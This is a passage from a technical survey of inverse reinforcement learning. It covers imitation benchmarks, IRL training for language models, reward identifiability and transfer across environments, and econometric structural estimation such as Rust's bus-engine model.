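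Zeng and colleagues prove that after $K$ rounds the average squared length of the gradient is of order $1/\sqrt{K}$, plus a term for errors in the estimated Q-values. Halving the length of the gradient can therefore take 16 times as many rounds. For a neural network, the theorem guarantees only that the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best fit. If the reward is linear, any such point is a maximum because the objective is concave. The constants in the proof also grow with the number of states and actions, so the theorem does little to explain the good results in large continuous problems.

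Those results came from five MuJoCo robots, with only five demonstrated trajectories for each. The table gives average scores over five runs. It includes f-IRL, an earlier method that fits a state-only reward by matching the states the demonstrator visits.

| Robot | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | f-IRL | Single-loop maximum likelihood | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 103 | 2,763 | 3,116 | 3,290 | 3,531 |
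| Half-Cheetah | 156 | 3,085 | 4,752 | 4,846 | 5,073 |
| Walker | 283 | 3,610 | 4,562 | 4,703 | 5,472 |
| Ant | 962 | 2,972 | 5,124 | 5,157 | 5,857 |
| Humanoid | 548 | 3,175 | 5,400 | 5,282 | 5,339 |

Behavioural cloning does very badly here, although it was competitive in Bermuda World. The tasks differ, but the number of demonstrations probably explains much of the contrast. A cloned policy that drifts into a state outside the demonstrations has no example to follow, and five trajectories leave out most states. The other methods train their policies in the simulator, where the policies can learn to return to demonstrated states. The lead over f-IRL is small, and f-IRL is ahead on the humanoid.

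Zeng and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the disabled ant, using a single demonstration. A new agent trained on their state-only reward scored 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL and 130 for AIRL. The best recovered reward therefore produced useful behaviour on a changed body, but the agent earned less than 60 percent of the 320 scored by an agent trained on the true reward.

In all these experiments, the learner could act in the environment. When that isn't possible, Zeng and colleagues propose first estimating the transition probabilities from the recorded data, then penalising state-action pairs where the estimate is unreliable. GLADIUS, an econometric method, does not estimate the transition probabilities.

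### Demonstrations for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state and the next token is the action, so the transitions are known and deterministic. Companies usually begin adapting a model by training it to predict the next token of good example answers, which is behavioural cloning. As in other uses of cloning, an early mistake can lead the model into text unlike any of its examples.

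Wulfmeier and colleagues ask whether inverse reinforcement learning makes better use of the same examples. They start from the χ² penalty and replace the reward by a policy and a value function, using the inversion equation. With values measured in units of λ and written $\bar V$, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\left[-\log\pi(a|s) + \lambda\big(\bar V(s) + \log\pi(a|s) - \gamma\bar V(s')\big)^2\right].$$

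The first term is ordinary next-token training. The expression in the inner brackets is, by the inversion equation, the reward implied by the policy and the values, divided by λ. The second term therefore keeps that reward small on the examples. It also ties each token to the next, because $\bar V(s')$ reappears as the current state's value in the next token's expression. At λ = 0, only plain imitation is left. The model never generates text during training, so the method takes much less compute than GAIL.

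The experiments tested the method on T5 and PaLM 2 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The tasks included summarising news articles and solving school mathematics problems. The evaluation measured answer quality and how much a model's answers resembled one another, because later training on human preferences works better with varied answers to compare.

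The inverse method matched or exceeded plain imitation in quality and gave more variety. Wulfmeier and colleagues describe the quality gains on the T5 models as small but notable, with the clearest improvements in mathematics and reasoning. Adding an entropy bonus to plain imitation was a poor substitute. It sharply reduced performance on the mathematics problems, and a bonus of 0.1 ruined the large models' summaries. GAIL needed more support than the offline method. Wulfmeier and colleagues had to start it from a model already trained by imitation and add loss terms to keep it stable.

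These results are mainly about a policy. Wulfmeier and colleagues also examine the rewards extracted from the examples and see signs that these rewards could support later training on human preferences, but call this a first step. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) belongs to the same line of work.

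## How much of the reward is identified, and when does it transfer to a new environment?

An estimation method returns a single reward, even when other rewards would fit unlimited data equally well. Identification is about what an observer could conclude about the reward from knowing the demonstrator's policy perfectly, so it limits what any of these methods can recover. Under a steep regulariser, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping, which is enough to predict behaviour in the original environment but usually not in a new one.

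### What a policy determines

Suppose the observer knows the regulariser and its temperature, the discount factor and the transition probabilities, and the demonstrator visits every state. If the regulariser is steep, the rewards that make the policy $\pi_E$ optimal are exactly

$$r(s,a) = t(s,a) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $t$ is the reward from the inversion formula and $v$ is any function of the state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved this for Shannon entropy in 2021, and Skalse and colleagues also derived it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to other steep regularisers.

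One direction of the proof is the familiar fact that adding a shaping term never changes the optimal policy. The other direction starts from any reward that makes $\pi_E$ optimal. Since $\pi_E$ gives every action positive probability, shifting probability between two actions cannot improve the objective to first order. As before, the soft Q-values must then equal the slope of the regulariser plus a constant that depends only on the state. Working out that constant gives $Q(s,a) = t(s,a) + V(s)$. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from both sides gives the formula above, with $V$ in place of $v$.

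The observer therefore learns all but one number per state. With 36 states and four actions, there are 144 rewards, and 36 numbers remain undetermined. The assumption about visits matters because the demonstrations include no choices in states the demonstrator never reaches.

If the temperature λ is unknown, the scale of the reward is also unidentified, because the policy depends only on the ratio of reward to λ. More demonstrations cannot separate the two, but outside information about the size of some reward can.

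### Actions the demonstrator never takes

Without steepness, the demonstrator may give some actions zero probability. It could start taking such an action but can't take it any less often, so half of the argument above fails. For those actions, optimality gives only an inequality, $Q(s,a) \le t(s,a) + V(s)$.

Jeon and colleagues' second demonstrator, who took four actions with probabilities 0, 0, ⅓ and ⅔, is an example. Under the Tsallis regulariser with $q = 2$ and $k = 1$, the two used actions have rewards of −8/9 and −2/9, but the observer learns only that the unused ones have rewards of at most −14/9. (All four can also move together by a constant.)

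Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an even simpler case, with one state and two actions that earn 0 and 2. Under Shannon entropy with λ = 1, the demonstrator takes the better action 88 percent of the time, and the observer recovers the reward difference of 2 exactly. If the regulariser is instead half the sum of squared probabilities, the demonstrator always takes the better action, so the observer learns only that the difference is at least 1.

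Under the Tsallis regulariser, the operator never repairs a good machine, so much of the information about the reward for doing so is lost. Even an observer who knew the other three rewards could conclude only that this one is below about 3, when the true figure is −3. This uncertainty wouldn't affect predictions for the same machine, but if running a good machine became much less profitable, the observer couldn't say when the operator would start repairing it.

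### Demonstrators who face limits

A constraint on the demonstrator's behaviour causes the same kind of problem, even when the regulariser is steep. In constrained inverse reinforcement learning, the demonstrator maximises regularised reward while keeping the discounted frequency of certain states or actions below a threshold. For example, a driver might want to arrive early but must keep the risk of a collision below some level.

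In the example with rewards of 0 and 2, suppose a rule allows the second action at most 75 percent of the time. The demonstrator would otherwise take it 88 percent of the time, so it takes it as often as the rule allows. An observer who ignores the rule infers a reward difference of log 3, or about 1.10. An observer who knows the rule learns only that the difference is at least 1.10, because every larger difference leads to the same behaviour.

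The constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained problem with a modified reward, which subtracts a penalty from each restricted action. Here the penalty is 0.90, which reduces the reward difference from 2 to 1.10. An observer who uses the modified reward will predict behaviour correctly while the limit stays the same. If someone lifts the limit, the observer will still predict that the demonstrator takes the restricted action 75 percent of the time, but the actual rate will rise to 88 percent.

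Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid of 36 cells. Two cells had a reward of 0.5, and the demonstrator had to limit its time in two rectangular areas. They recovered rewards from the exact occupancy measure, with and without modelling the limits. The table gives the loss in regularised reward per step when an agent optimises each recovered reward with the limits removed.

| | Rewards only on the 20 boundary cells | Rewards on all 36 cells |
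|---|---|---|
| Limits modelled | less than 10⁻¹² | 0.0017 |
| Limits ignored | 0.29 | 0.59 |

When the method ignored the limits, the more flexible class of rewards had matched the constrained behaviour better but did worse in this test. A more flexible reward could reproduce the effect of the limits with penalties on cells, and those penalties stayed in the reward after the limits were gone.

### Why shaping becomes harmful in a new environment

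Suppose the observer recovers the true reward plus a shaping term, $v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$. The term has no effect in the original environment because it cancels along every trajectory. If the transition probabilities change to $P'$, the part that still cancels is $v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P'(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$. What remains is

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P'(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a)\big]\,v(s').$$

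This is an error in the reward. It favours an action if the change makes states with a high $v$ more likely after that action.

This error explains why an agent that optimises log π keeps repairing a worn machine at the old rate after repairs begin to fail half the time. The reward log π omits the operator's state values, so $v$ is minus the value function. The remaining term for repairing a worn machine is a quarter of the difference between the two state values, or 1.93. Using log π on the new machine is therefore equivalent to using the true reward plus a bonus of 1.93 for every repair of a worn machine, which exactly offsets the lower chance of success.

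The old reward still works after some changes to the environment. For example, if the probability of leading to a good machine rose by the same amount for every action in both states, the remaining term would be a constant, and adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect behaviour.

If $v$ is constant, the shaping term is a constant reward and doesn't change the optimal behaviour in any environment. For any other $v$, the shaping term can lead to the wrong behaviour after an arbitrarily small change in the transitions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, however small the permitted change, there are two new transition laws for which only rewards that differ from the true one by a constant lead to the right behaviour under both. An observer who wants a reward to work exactly under arbitrary new transitions therefore has to identify it up to a constant. A demonstrator in one environment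 doesn't provide enough information for this unless the observer restricts the possible rewards.

### Restricting the reward

One restriction is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, as Amin, Jiang and Singh did in 2017. With Shannon entropy, the expressions for $r(s,a)$ and $r(s,b)$ must then be equal for any two actions, which gives

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,b)\big]\,v(s') = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_E(a|s)}{\pi_E(b|s)}.$$

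The observer knows everything in this equation except $v$. A demonstrator who prefers action $a$ must prefer it because of where it leads, so each preference provides information about the value of states. The equations determine $v$ up to a constant if the differences between the actions' transition probabilities have rank $|S|-1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. This rank condition means that every non-constant $v$ affects at least one choice. Kim, Garg and colleagues gave necessary and sufficient conditions for deterministic environments in 2021.

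The condition fails completely if actions don't affect the next state. A demonstrator with a state-only reward then has no reason to prefer one action over another, whatever the reward is.

The machine satisfies the rank condition, but the assumption of a state-only reward is false because repairs cost money. Under that assumption, a worn machine would have to be worth about 32 more than a good one to explain why the operator almost never repairs a good machine, but a good machine would have to be worth 1.7 more than a worn one to explain why the operator usually repairs a worn machine. No state-only reward can satisfy both conditions, so the data would be enough to detect the mistake.

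The observer can instead assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a single demonstrator is enough to identify such a reward exactly if no combination of the features is a shaping term. When there are limits on behaviour, their costs must not overlap with the features either. If the features can express a constant reward, the reward can be identified at best up to a constant.

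Suppose the only features are productive runs and repairs. Running a worn machine then earns zero, and a repair has the same reward in both states. At λ = 1, the first condition gives the worn state a value of 2.42, and the second gives the good state a value of 10.14. The rewards are then 7 for a productive run and −3 for a repair. If λ is unknown, the observer learns only that these rewards are 7λ and −3λ. If an account book also showed that a productive run earns 7, the observer could determine both the temperature λ and the cost of a repair.

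Econometricians use a related restriction in which they assume that the reward of an anchor action is known. All these restrictions add information that does not come from the demonstrator's behaviour, so the recovered reward is only as reliable as the restriction used.

### Watching the same reward in two environments

A second demonstrator can replace the restriction. Suppose that two demonstrators have the same reward and temperature but act under transition probabilities $P^1$ and $P^2$, with discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. Each policy gives an expression for the reward, and the two expressions must agree:

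$$\lambda\log\pi^1 + v^1 - \gamma_1P^1v^1 = \lambda\log\pi^2 + v^2 - \gamma_2P^2v^2.$$

Each state-action pair gives one equation in $2|S|$ unknowns, the entries of the two value functions. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward changes both value functions without changing either policy. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the coefficient matrix has rank $2|S|-1$. A computer can check this rank directly, whereas checking an earlier equivalent condition from Cao, Cohen and Szpruch meant ruling out whole families of functions.

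Suppose a second operator has the same rewards, but its repairs of a worn machine fail half the time. The coefficients then have rank 3, as the condition requires for two states. The observer can work out from the two policies that a good machine is worth 7.72 more than a worn one to the first operator. This determines all four rewards up to a common constant. The observer still needs to know the temperature λ because, for the same two policies, doubling λ doubles both value functions and the reward.

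The two demonstrators can even share an environment if one is more patient than the other. Rolland and colleagues show that if the demonstrators' discount factors are known and different, the reward is identified up to a constant under the same rank condition needed to identify a state-only reward from a single demonstrator. This condition requires the actions to differ enough in where they lead.

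The reward can't be fully identified, however many demonstrators there are, if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. Rolland and colleagues give the weather and stock market fluctuations as examples. An investor may enjoy days when the market rises, but if their trades can't move the market, this enjoyment doesn't affect their choices. This ambiguity seems less serious than the others because it leads to wrong predictions only in an environment where the agent can influence that part of the state.

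Transferring the reward to one particular new environment may also require less than identifying it up to a constant. Any change to the reward that is consistent with both demonstrators' behaviour must be potential shaping in the new environment too. Rolland and colleagues state a condition for this kind of transfer, which an observer can use to check whether two demonstrators are enough for that environment.

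### When the rank condition is misleading

The rank condition is either met or not, and it does not account for the error that real data always contain. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) construct an example that satisfies the condition but in which a reward with the wrong sign fits both demonstrators almost perfectly.

The example has two states and two actions, with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and Shannon entropy regularisation. The true reward is 1 per period in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the demonstrator does. In the second environment, this probability is 0.25, except that taking the first action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The candidate reward is the true reward multiplied by −1, so it is −1 per period in state 1 and 0 in state 0.

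The first demonstrator can't influence anything and chooses at random under either reward, so the reversed reward fits exactly. The second demonstrator has a slight reason to avoid the first action in state 0. With β = 0.01, it takes this action 49.8 percent of the time under the true reward and would take it 50.2 percent of the time under the reversed reward. An observer would need about 130,000 choices in state 0 to have a 95 percent chance of telling the two rewards apart, even though the rank condition holds for every positive β.

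In a third environment, the first action in state 0 keeps the process there, the other action leads to state 1, and state 1 is permanent. (The paper's printed formula swaps the two states, apparently by mistake, since only the version described here gives the paper's figure for the loss.) An agent with the true reward leaves state 0 in 79 percent of periods, compared with 4 percent for an agent with the reversed reward. If the two starting states are equally likely, the agent with the reversed reward loses about 4.81 of a possible 16.2 in discounted reward and entropy.

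Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can raise the rank of a matrix, so two indistinguishable environments may pass the test. Rolland and colleagues warn about this and derive a separate condition for approximate transition matrices.

### Angles between environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank with a measure of how different two environments are. For each environment, the possible shaping terms form a subspace of the space of all rewards, like a line or plane through the origin. Principal angles describe how two such subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest such angle among directions at right angles to those already chosen.

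The first angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second angle, $\theta_2$, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds. The larger it is, the more clearly the two environments separate shaping from real differences in reward. In the example with the reversed reward and β = 0.01, it is about 0.4 degrees. Between the operator's original machine and one on which half of all repairs fail, it is about 9 degrees, and it would be about 22 degrees if every repair failed.

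These angles can all be zero even when the transitions are quite different. For example, the next state might be 0 with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, regardless of state and action. The two environments have the same shaping terms, so all the angles between them are zero.

To turn the angle into a guarantee, we need to relate a reward's fit to its accuracy. Let $d$ be the distance between two rewards after removing any difference due to shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss from optimising one reward when the other is correct satisfies

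$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\,d^2 \le \text{loss} \le \frac{1}{2\eta}\,d^2.$$

The constant η measures how strongly the regulariser curves, and σ depends on how small the optimal action probabilities can become. The left-hand inequality means that a reward can fit a demonstrator well only if it is close to the true reward, apart from shaping. This inequality fails without a steep regulariser, because the reward for an unused action can then be arbitrarily low without worsening the fit.

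Each demonstrator therefore confines the true reward to a narrow strip around the recovered reward and its shaped versions. Two demonstrators give two strips, and the true reward must be where they overlap. Strips that cross at a wide angle have a small overlap, but nearly parallel strips overlap over a long distance, and the true reward could be far away. If both demonstrators fall short of the optimum for the recovered reward by at most $\hat\varepsilon$, then in any new environment

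$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}.$$

For the machine, moving from 9 to 22 degrees would reduce the bound by a factor of about 6 if nothing else changed. A second operator is most informative when their actions have consequences as different as possible from those on the first machine.

The remaining constants are large. With Shannon entropy, the bound contains the factor

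$$\exp\left(\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)\lambda}\right),$$

where $R$ is the largest reward allowed. For the machine, with $R = 7$, γ = ½ and λ = 1, this factor alone is more than a trillion. It appears because softmax probabilities shrink exponentially as an action gets worse, so behaviour contains very little information about bad actions. A lower temperature makes the problem worse.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour get a better bound when the regulariser is Tsallis entropy with $q = 1/2$. Unlike the version with $q = 2$, this regulariser is steep. The probability of a bad action falls only as the inverse square of its disadvantage, so the exponential factor in the bound becomes polynomial. The improvement comes from a demonstrator who behaves differently, so an observer cannot improve the guarantee for a softmax demonstrator by assuming a different regulariser.

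A single demonstrator can still provide an approximate guarantee for similar environments. Let $\theta_{\max}$ be the largest principal angle between the old and new environments, and $D$ the largest distance between two rewards the observer considers possible. Then

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\ D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\right\}.$$

More demonstrations reduce the first term but not the second, which comes from shaping and depends on how far the environment has changed. The bound can therefore support reusing a learned reward when the transitions change slightly. General transfer from two demonstrators requires a large angle between their environments, whereas transfer from one demonstrator requires a small angle between the old environment and the new one.

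### How many demonstrations does transfer need?

These guarantees assume that the observer has found a reward that fits well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an algorithm for finding one from finite data. It applies the gradient method from the previous section to all the demonstrators' environments at once, summing the differences between observed and predicted frequencies before each update to the reward.

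For $K$ demonstrators and rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1, a sufficient number of trajectories from each is

$$\frac{128K}{\hat\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{6|S||A|}{\delta},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With two demonstrators, 36 states, four actions, $\hat\varepsilon$ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 250,000 trajectories from each demonstrator. The algorithm also needs about 100,000 rounds. For useful transfer, $\hat\varepsilon$ would have to be much smaller than 0.1 because of the constants above, and the number of trajectories grows with $1/\hat\varepsilon^2$. These are worst-case bounds, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether they can be tightened.

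The transfer constants don't apply if the aim is only to perform well in the original environment. For rewards built from $d$ features, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2023 that about $(32R^2/\varepsilon^2)\log(2d/\delta)$ trajectories are enough to keep the loss below $\varepsilon$, where $R$ is here the largest feature value. Good imitation is therefore little evidence that a reward will transfer to a new environment.

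In their 2024 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran an experiment on a six-by-six grid with four actions. With probability β, wind pushes the agent one cell further than it intended. One demonstrator faces a north wind and the other an east wind with the same β, so the angle between their environments grows with β. They tested β values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 trajectories of 100 steps. They drew ten true rewards at random, each placing +1 or −1 on ten state-action pairs, and set λ to 0.3.

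They tested the recovered rewards in an environment with a full-strength south wind, and in a windless one where each action moved the agent in a different direction from before. Stronger wind during the demonstrations brought the recovered reward closer to the true one and reduced the loss in both tests, especially the one with changed actions. When the angle was small, the result depended heavily on the algorithm's starting reward, as the theory predicts, because the data then barely move the reward along the directions that the two environments fail to separate.

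The experiment also needed a lot of data for such a small grid. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to overfitting, because a reward with a separate entry for every state and action can fit chance variation in the data. They suggest using fewer features, which would also leave fewer unknowns to determine from the two environments.

### A unique answer by convention

Statistical work can also avoid the ambiguity by choosing one reward from the family. Belomestny and colleagues studied least-squares reward reconstruction in 2025. In its simplest form, a least-squares rule picks the $v$ that minimises the sum of squared rewards. That choice is unique, so an analyst can study how quickly an estimate converges to it as the data grow.

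For the operator's machine, this rule gives the following rewards.

| State | Action | True reward | Least-squares reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 7 | 3.66 |
| good | repair | −3 | −4.97 |
| worn | run | 0 | 0.78 |
| worn | repair | −3 | 0.53 |

Both columns predict the same behaviour on this machine. The least-squares column gives repairing a worn machine a small positive reward, although the operator pays 3 for it. An estimate can therefore converge quickly to the least-squares reward and still give wrong predictions when repairs become less reliable.

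## How do the assumptions compare with those of structural estimation in economics?

Econometricians face the same ambiguity, but a reward chosen by convention is of limited use to them. They mostly want to predict what people will do after a tax, price or rule changes, and whether those people will be better off. Their method, structural estimation, fits preferences (and sometimes beliefs) to observed choices using an explicit model of optimal behaviour. In its most common form, the model predicts the same choices as entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning. Econometricians usually state the model's assumptions one by one, which makes it easier to see what each contributes.

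### Harold Zurcher's buses

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the city bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided, for every bus, whether to keep the engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. His records covered 162 buses between December 1974 and May 1985, and Rust fitted the model to the 104 newest, on which Zurcher had replaced 60 engines.

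Zurcher replaced engines after more than 200,000 miles on average, but the mileage at replacement ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000. Shum, in *Lecture notes*, points out that if the observer saw everything Zurcher saw, the optimal rule would be a fixed mileage cutoff. Such a rule can't explain why Zurcher replaced one engine and kept another with the same mileage. Rust's model therefore includes payoffs that Zurcher sees but the observer doesn't.

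The state $x$ is the mileage since the last replacement, in steps of 5,000 miles. The reward has only two unknown numbers, a replacement cost $R$ and a slope $c$:

$$r(x,\text{keep}) = -0.001\,c\,x, \qquad r(x,\text{replace}) = -R.$$

The running cost covers maintenance, fuel, insurance and whatever Zurcher thought a breakdown would cost the company in lost goodwill. Rust had no separate data on these items, so he could estimate only their sum, relative to the cost of running a new engine.

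The table gives Rust's estimates for all 104 buses, as reported in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2023), with standard errors in brackets. One column assumes a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 and the other assumes that Zurcher ignored the future. The estimates are in units of λ, the scale of the hidden payoffs. The last two rows convert them to dollars, using the average replacement cost of $8,062 from Zurcher's accounts.

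| | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost $R$ | 9.76 (1.23) | 7.31 (0.51) |
| Running-cost slope $c$ | 2.63 (0.62) | 70.3 (10.8) |
| Log-likelihood | −6,055 | −6,062 |
| Value of one unit | $826 | $1,104 |
| Extra running cost per month at 200,000 miles | $87 | $3,100 |

The forward-looking model fits the data better (p = 0.0004), though the evidence is weaker within groups of buses (p = 0.03 and 0.05). Ferrall also found a rounding error in how the original code handled mileage in replacement months, but correcting it hardly changed the test result.

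The two models differ far more in their rewards than in their fit. If Zurcher cares about later months, he replaces an engine to save $87 a month for years, but if he ignores them, he needs to save thousands of dollars this month. Anyone who has seen a bus company's accounts could probably rule out a monthly saving that large without a statistical test.

### What the model assumes

The hidden payoff $\varepsilon(a)$ is added to the reward of each action, so it can make replacement more or less attractive this month but can't change how much an extra mile affects the reward. With λ worth $826, each hidden payoff has a standard deviation of about $1,060 a month. That is much larger than the running-cost difference of $87, so in the model, much of the month-to-month timing comes from things that Rust didn't observe.

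Conditional independence restricts how the hidden payoffs develop over time:

$$p(s',\varepsilon'|s,\varepsilon,a) = g(\varepsilon'|s')\,P(s'|s,a).$$

In the model, given the observed states and the action, this month's hidden payoffs don't affect next month's hidden payoffs or mileage. If Zurcher hears a knock in an engine, the knock will still be there next month, but in the model he draws a fresh hidden payoff, so waiting looks more attractive than it is. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say it is made for computational convenience. Without it, the observer would have to track everything Zurcher might remember about each bus. Bayesian simulation methods developed since 2009 can relax the assumption, but they require considerable computation.

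The formula also assumes that the company doesn't control how far each bus is driven. In fact, the company moved older buses to charter work and quiet routes as a substitute for replacing their engines. Rust acknowledged that the model was "not strictly correct" on this point, and chose the newest buses partly because their use was more uniform.

The hidden payoffs follow the extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, which yields the softmax rule. Normally distributed payoffs seem just as natural, but they give no such formula for the choice probabilities, so the observer would need to approximate them numerically at every step. The red-bus/blue-bus problem can't arise here because there are only two actions.

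Rational expectations is the assumption that the chooser's beliefs about what happens next match the true transition probabilities. This assumption let Rust estimate Zurcher's beliefs from odometer readings. In a typical month, a bus stayed in the same 5,000-mile step with probability 0.35, moved up one step with probability 0.64 and moved up two with probability 0.01.

An agent's mistaken belief distorts the inferred reward when the observer assumes the belief is correct. Suppose the machine operator from earlier thinks that every repair works, when half the repairs of a worn machine fail. The operator still repairs the machine on 70 percent of the days when it is worn. An observer who knows the rewards for running and assumes the operator knows the true failure rate will mistake the operator's optimism for a low repair cost, and infer that a repair costs about 1.07 instead of 3.

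When the reward is known, an observer can estimate the agent's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis in which Anderson and co-authors assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. This let them infer what servers believed about their chances with each direction of serve, and they attributed suboptimal play to distorted beliefs.

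Economists usually fix the discount factor in advance, as in Rust's two columns. Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that choices can identify the discount factor under rational expectations if the observer also restricts the rewards. For example, if some feature of the state affects only future rewards, a chooser who responds to it today must care about the future.

### Solving the problem for every guess

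Rust's method, the nested fixed point algorithm, has one loop inside another. The observer first estimates the transition probabilities, then guesses $R$ and $c$. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for that guess, which gives a replacement probability at each mileage. The outer loop computes the likelihood of Zurcher's choices under those replacement probabilities and adjusts the guess to increase the likelihood until it stops rising.

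The result is the maximum likelihood estimate, which uses the data efficiently and has standard errors from ordinary statistical theory. The disadvantage is the amount of computation in the inner loop. Each step of Newton's method, a common way to solve it, needs a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of states. This is manageable for Rust's 90 mileage states, but adding a second variable with 90 values would multiply the work per step by 729,000.

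Su and Judd proposed in 2012 to search over rewards and values together, with the Bellman equation as a constraint, and reported a large gain in speed. Rawat and Rust attribute this gain to the slow inner loop of the method used for comparison, and say the two approaches take roughly the same time when the inner loop uses Newton's method.

### Reading values from choice frequencies

Hotz and Miller avoided the inner loop in 1993. The observer doesn't need to compute what the chooser will do later, because the data already include what choosers did in later states.

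The first stage estimates the action probabilities $\hat\pi$ in each state from observed frequencies. Their log-ratios give the differences between soft Q-values. For a linear reward $r = w\cdot\phi$, the second stage computes the feature totals that follow each action, and the hidden payoffs that the chooser can expect later:

$$M(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s'|s,a)\,\hat\pi(a'|s')\,M(s',a'),$$
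$$E(s,a) = \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s'|s,a)\,\hat\pi(a'|s')\big[-\lambda\log\hat\pi(a'|s') + E(s',a')\big].$$

Both equations are linear, and the observer solves them only once because neither contains $w$. The soft Q-values are then $w\cdot M + E$, and $w$ can be estimated by an ordinary logit regression.

For the machine, with λ = 1, compare repairing a worn machine with leaving it. Repairing leads on average to 0.454 more discounted productive runs and 0.681 more discounted repairs (counting today's), and to 0.275 less in later hidden payoffs. The difference in Q-values has to match the log-ratio of the observed probabilities:

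$$0.454\,w_{\text{run}} + 0.681\,w_{\text{repair}} - 0.275 = \log\frac{0.702}{0.298} = 0.859.$$

If a productive run is worth 7, a repair must be worth −3. The choices in the good state supply another equation, so the observer could also estimate both weights together.

The method needs reliable choice frequencies in every state. In Rust's sample, Zurcher never replaced an engine with less than about 121,000 miles, so the raw frequency of replacement is zero in the lowest 24 mileage steps and its logarithm is minus infinity. An analyst has to smooth the frequencies across neighbouring mileages, and the estimates then depend partly on the smoothing. Zeng and colleagues warn that the problem grows with the number of state variables, because most combinations of their values appear rarely or never in the data. Poor first-stage frequencies can then bias the estimated reward substantially.

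### Swapping the loops

Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced this dependence in 2002 with nested pseudo-likelihood. The observer starts from estimated choice probabilities and computes the future value of following them. The observer then chooses the reward weights that best explain the data, holding those values fixed. The softmax rule with the new weights gives updated choice probabilities, and the cycle repeats. Rust's algorithm solves the decision problem at each step of the search for the reward. Nested pseudo-likelihood completes a whole search for the reward between policy updates, so it needs far fewer policy updates.

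The machine example shows how the correction works when the first stage is deliberately bad and assumes that the operator tosses a coin in both states. The observer knows the rewards for running and has unlimited data. The first round gives a repair cost of only 1.14, because an operator who tosses coins would waste much of the benefit of a good machine. The probabilities implied by that estimate are already close to the observed ones, and the second round gives 3.00. Convergence is unusually quick because there are only two states.

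Small errors in the starting probabilities matter little because a small change of policy near the optimum has almost no effect on value. Aguirregabiria and Mira used this to show that first-stage noise doesn't reduce the precision of the estimate in large samples. If the iteration converges, it reaches the estimate that the nested fixed point algorithm would get from the same choice data. Convergence isn't guaranteed. Each round also requires valuing a policy in every state, so large problems still take a lot of computation.

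Machine learning researchers adopted the idea later. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) used estimated choice probabilities to avoid solving for the value function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) then showed that maximum causal entropy and all three econometric methods solve problems from a single class. The objective, policy and gradient have a common form. The methods differ in whether they compute the optimal soft value function exactly or approximate it from an estimated policy. A researcher can therefore choose between them based on the size of the problem and the quality of the data, without also choosing between a theory of entropy and a theory of hidden payoffs.

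### Anchor actions

None of these algorithms removes the ambiguity due to potential shaping. Rust's formula for the reward does so by assumption, since it replaces 180 reward values (two for each of 90 mileage steps) with two parameters. Magnac and Thesmar studied a more general solution in 2002, in which the observer knows the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state.

The anchor supplies exactly one missing number per state. If $a_0$ is the anchor, the softmax rule and the Bellman equation give

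$$V(s) = r(s,a_0) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a_0)\,V(s') - \lambda\log\pi(a_0|s).$$

The only unknown on the right is $V$. Each state has one such equation, and because γ is below 1, the equations have a single solution. The inversion formula then gives every other reward. For the machine, suppose running is the anchor action, with known rewards of 7 and 0 in the two states. The equations give state values of 10.14 and 2.42, and the inversion formula gives a reward of −3 for repairing in both states.

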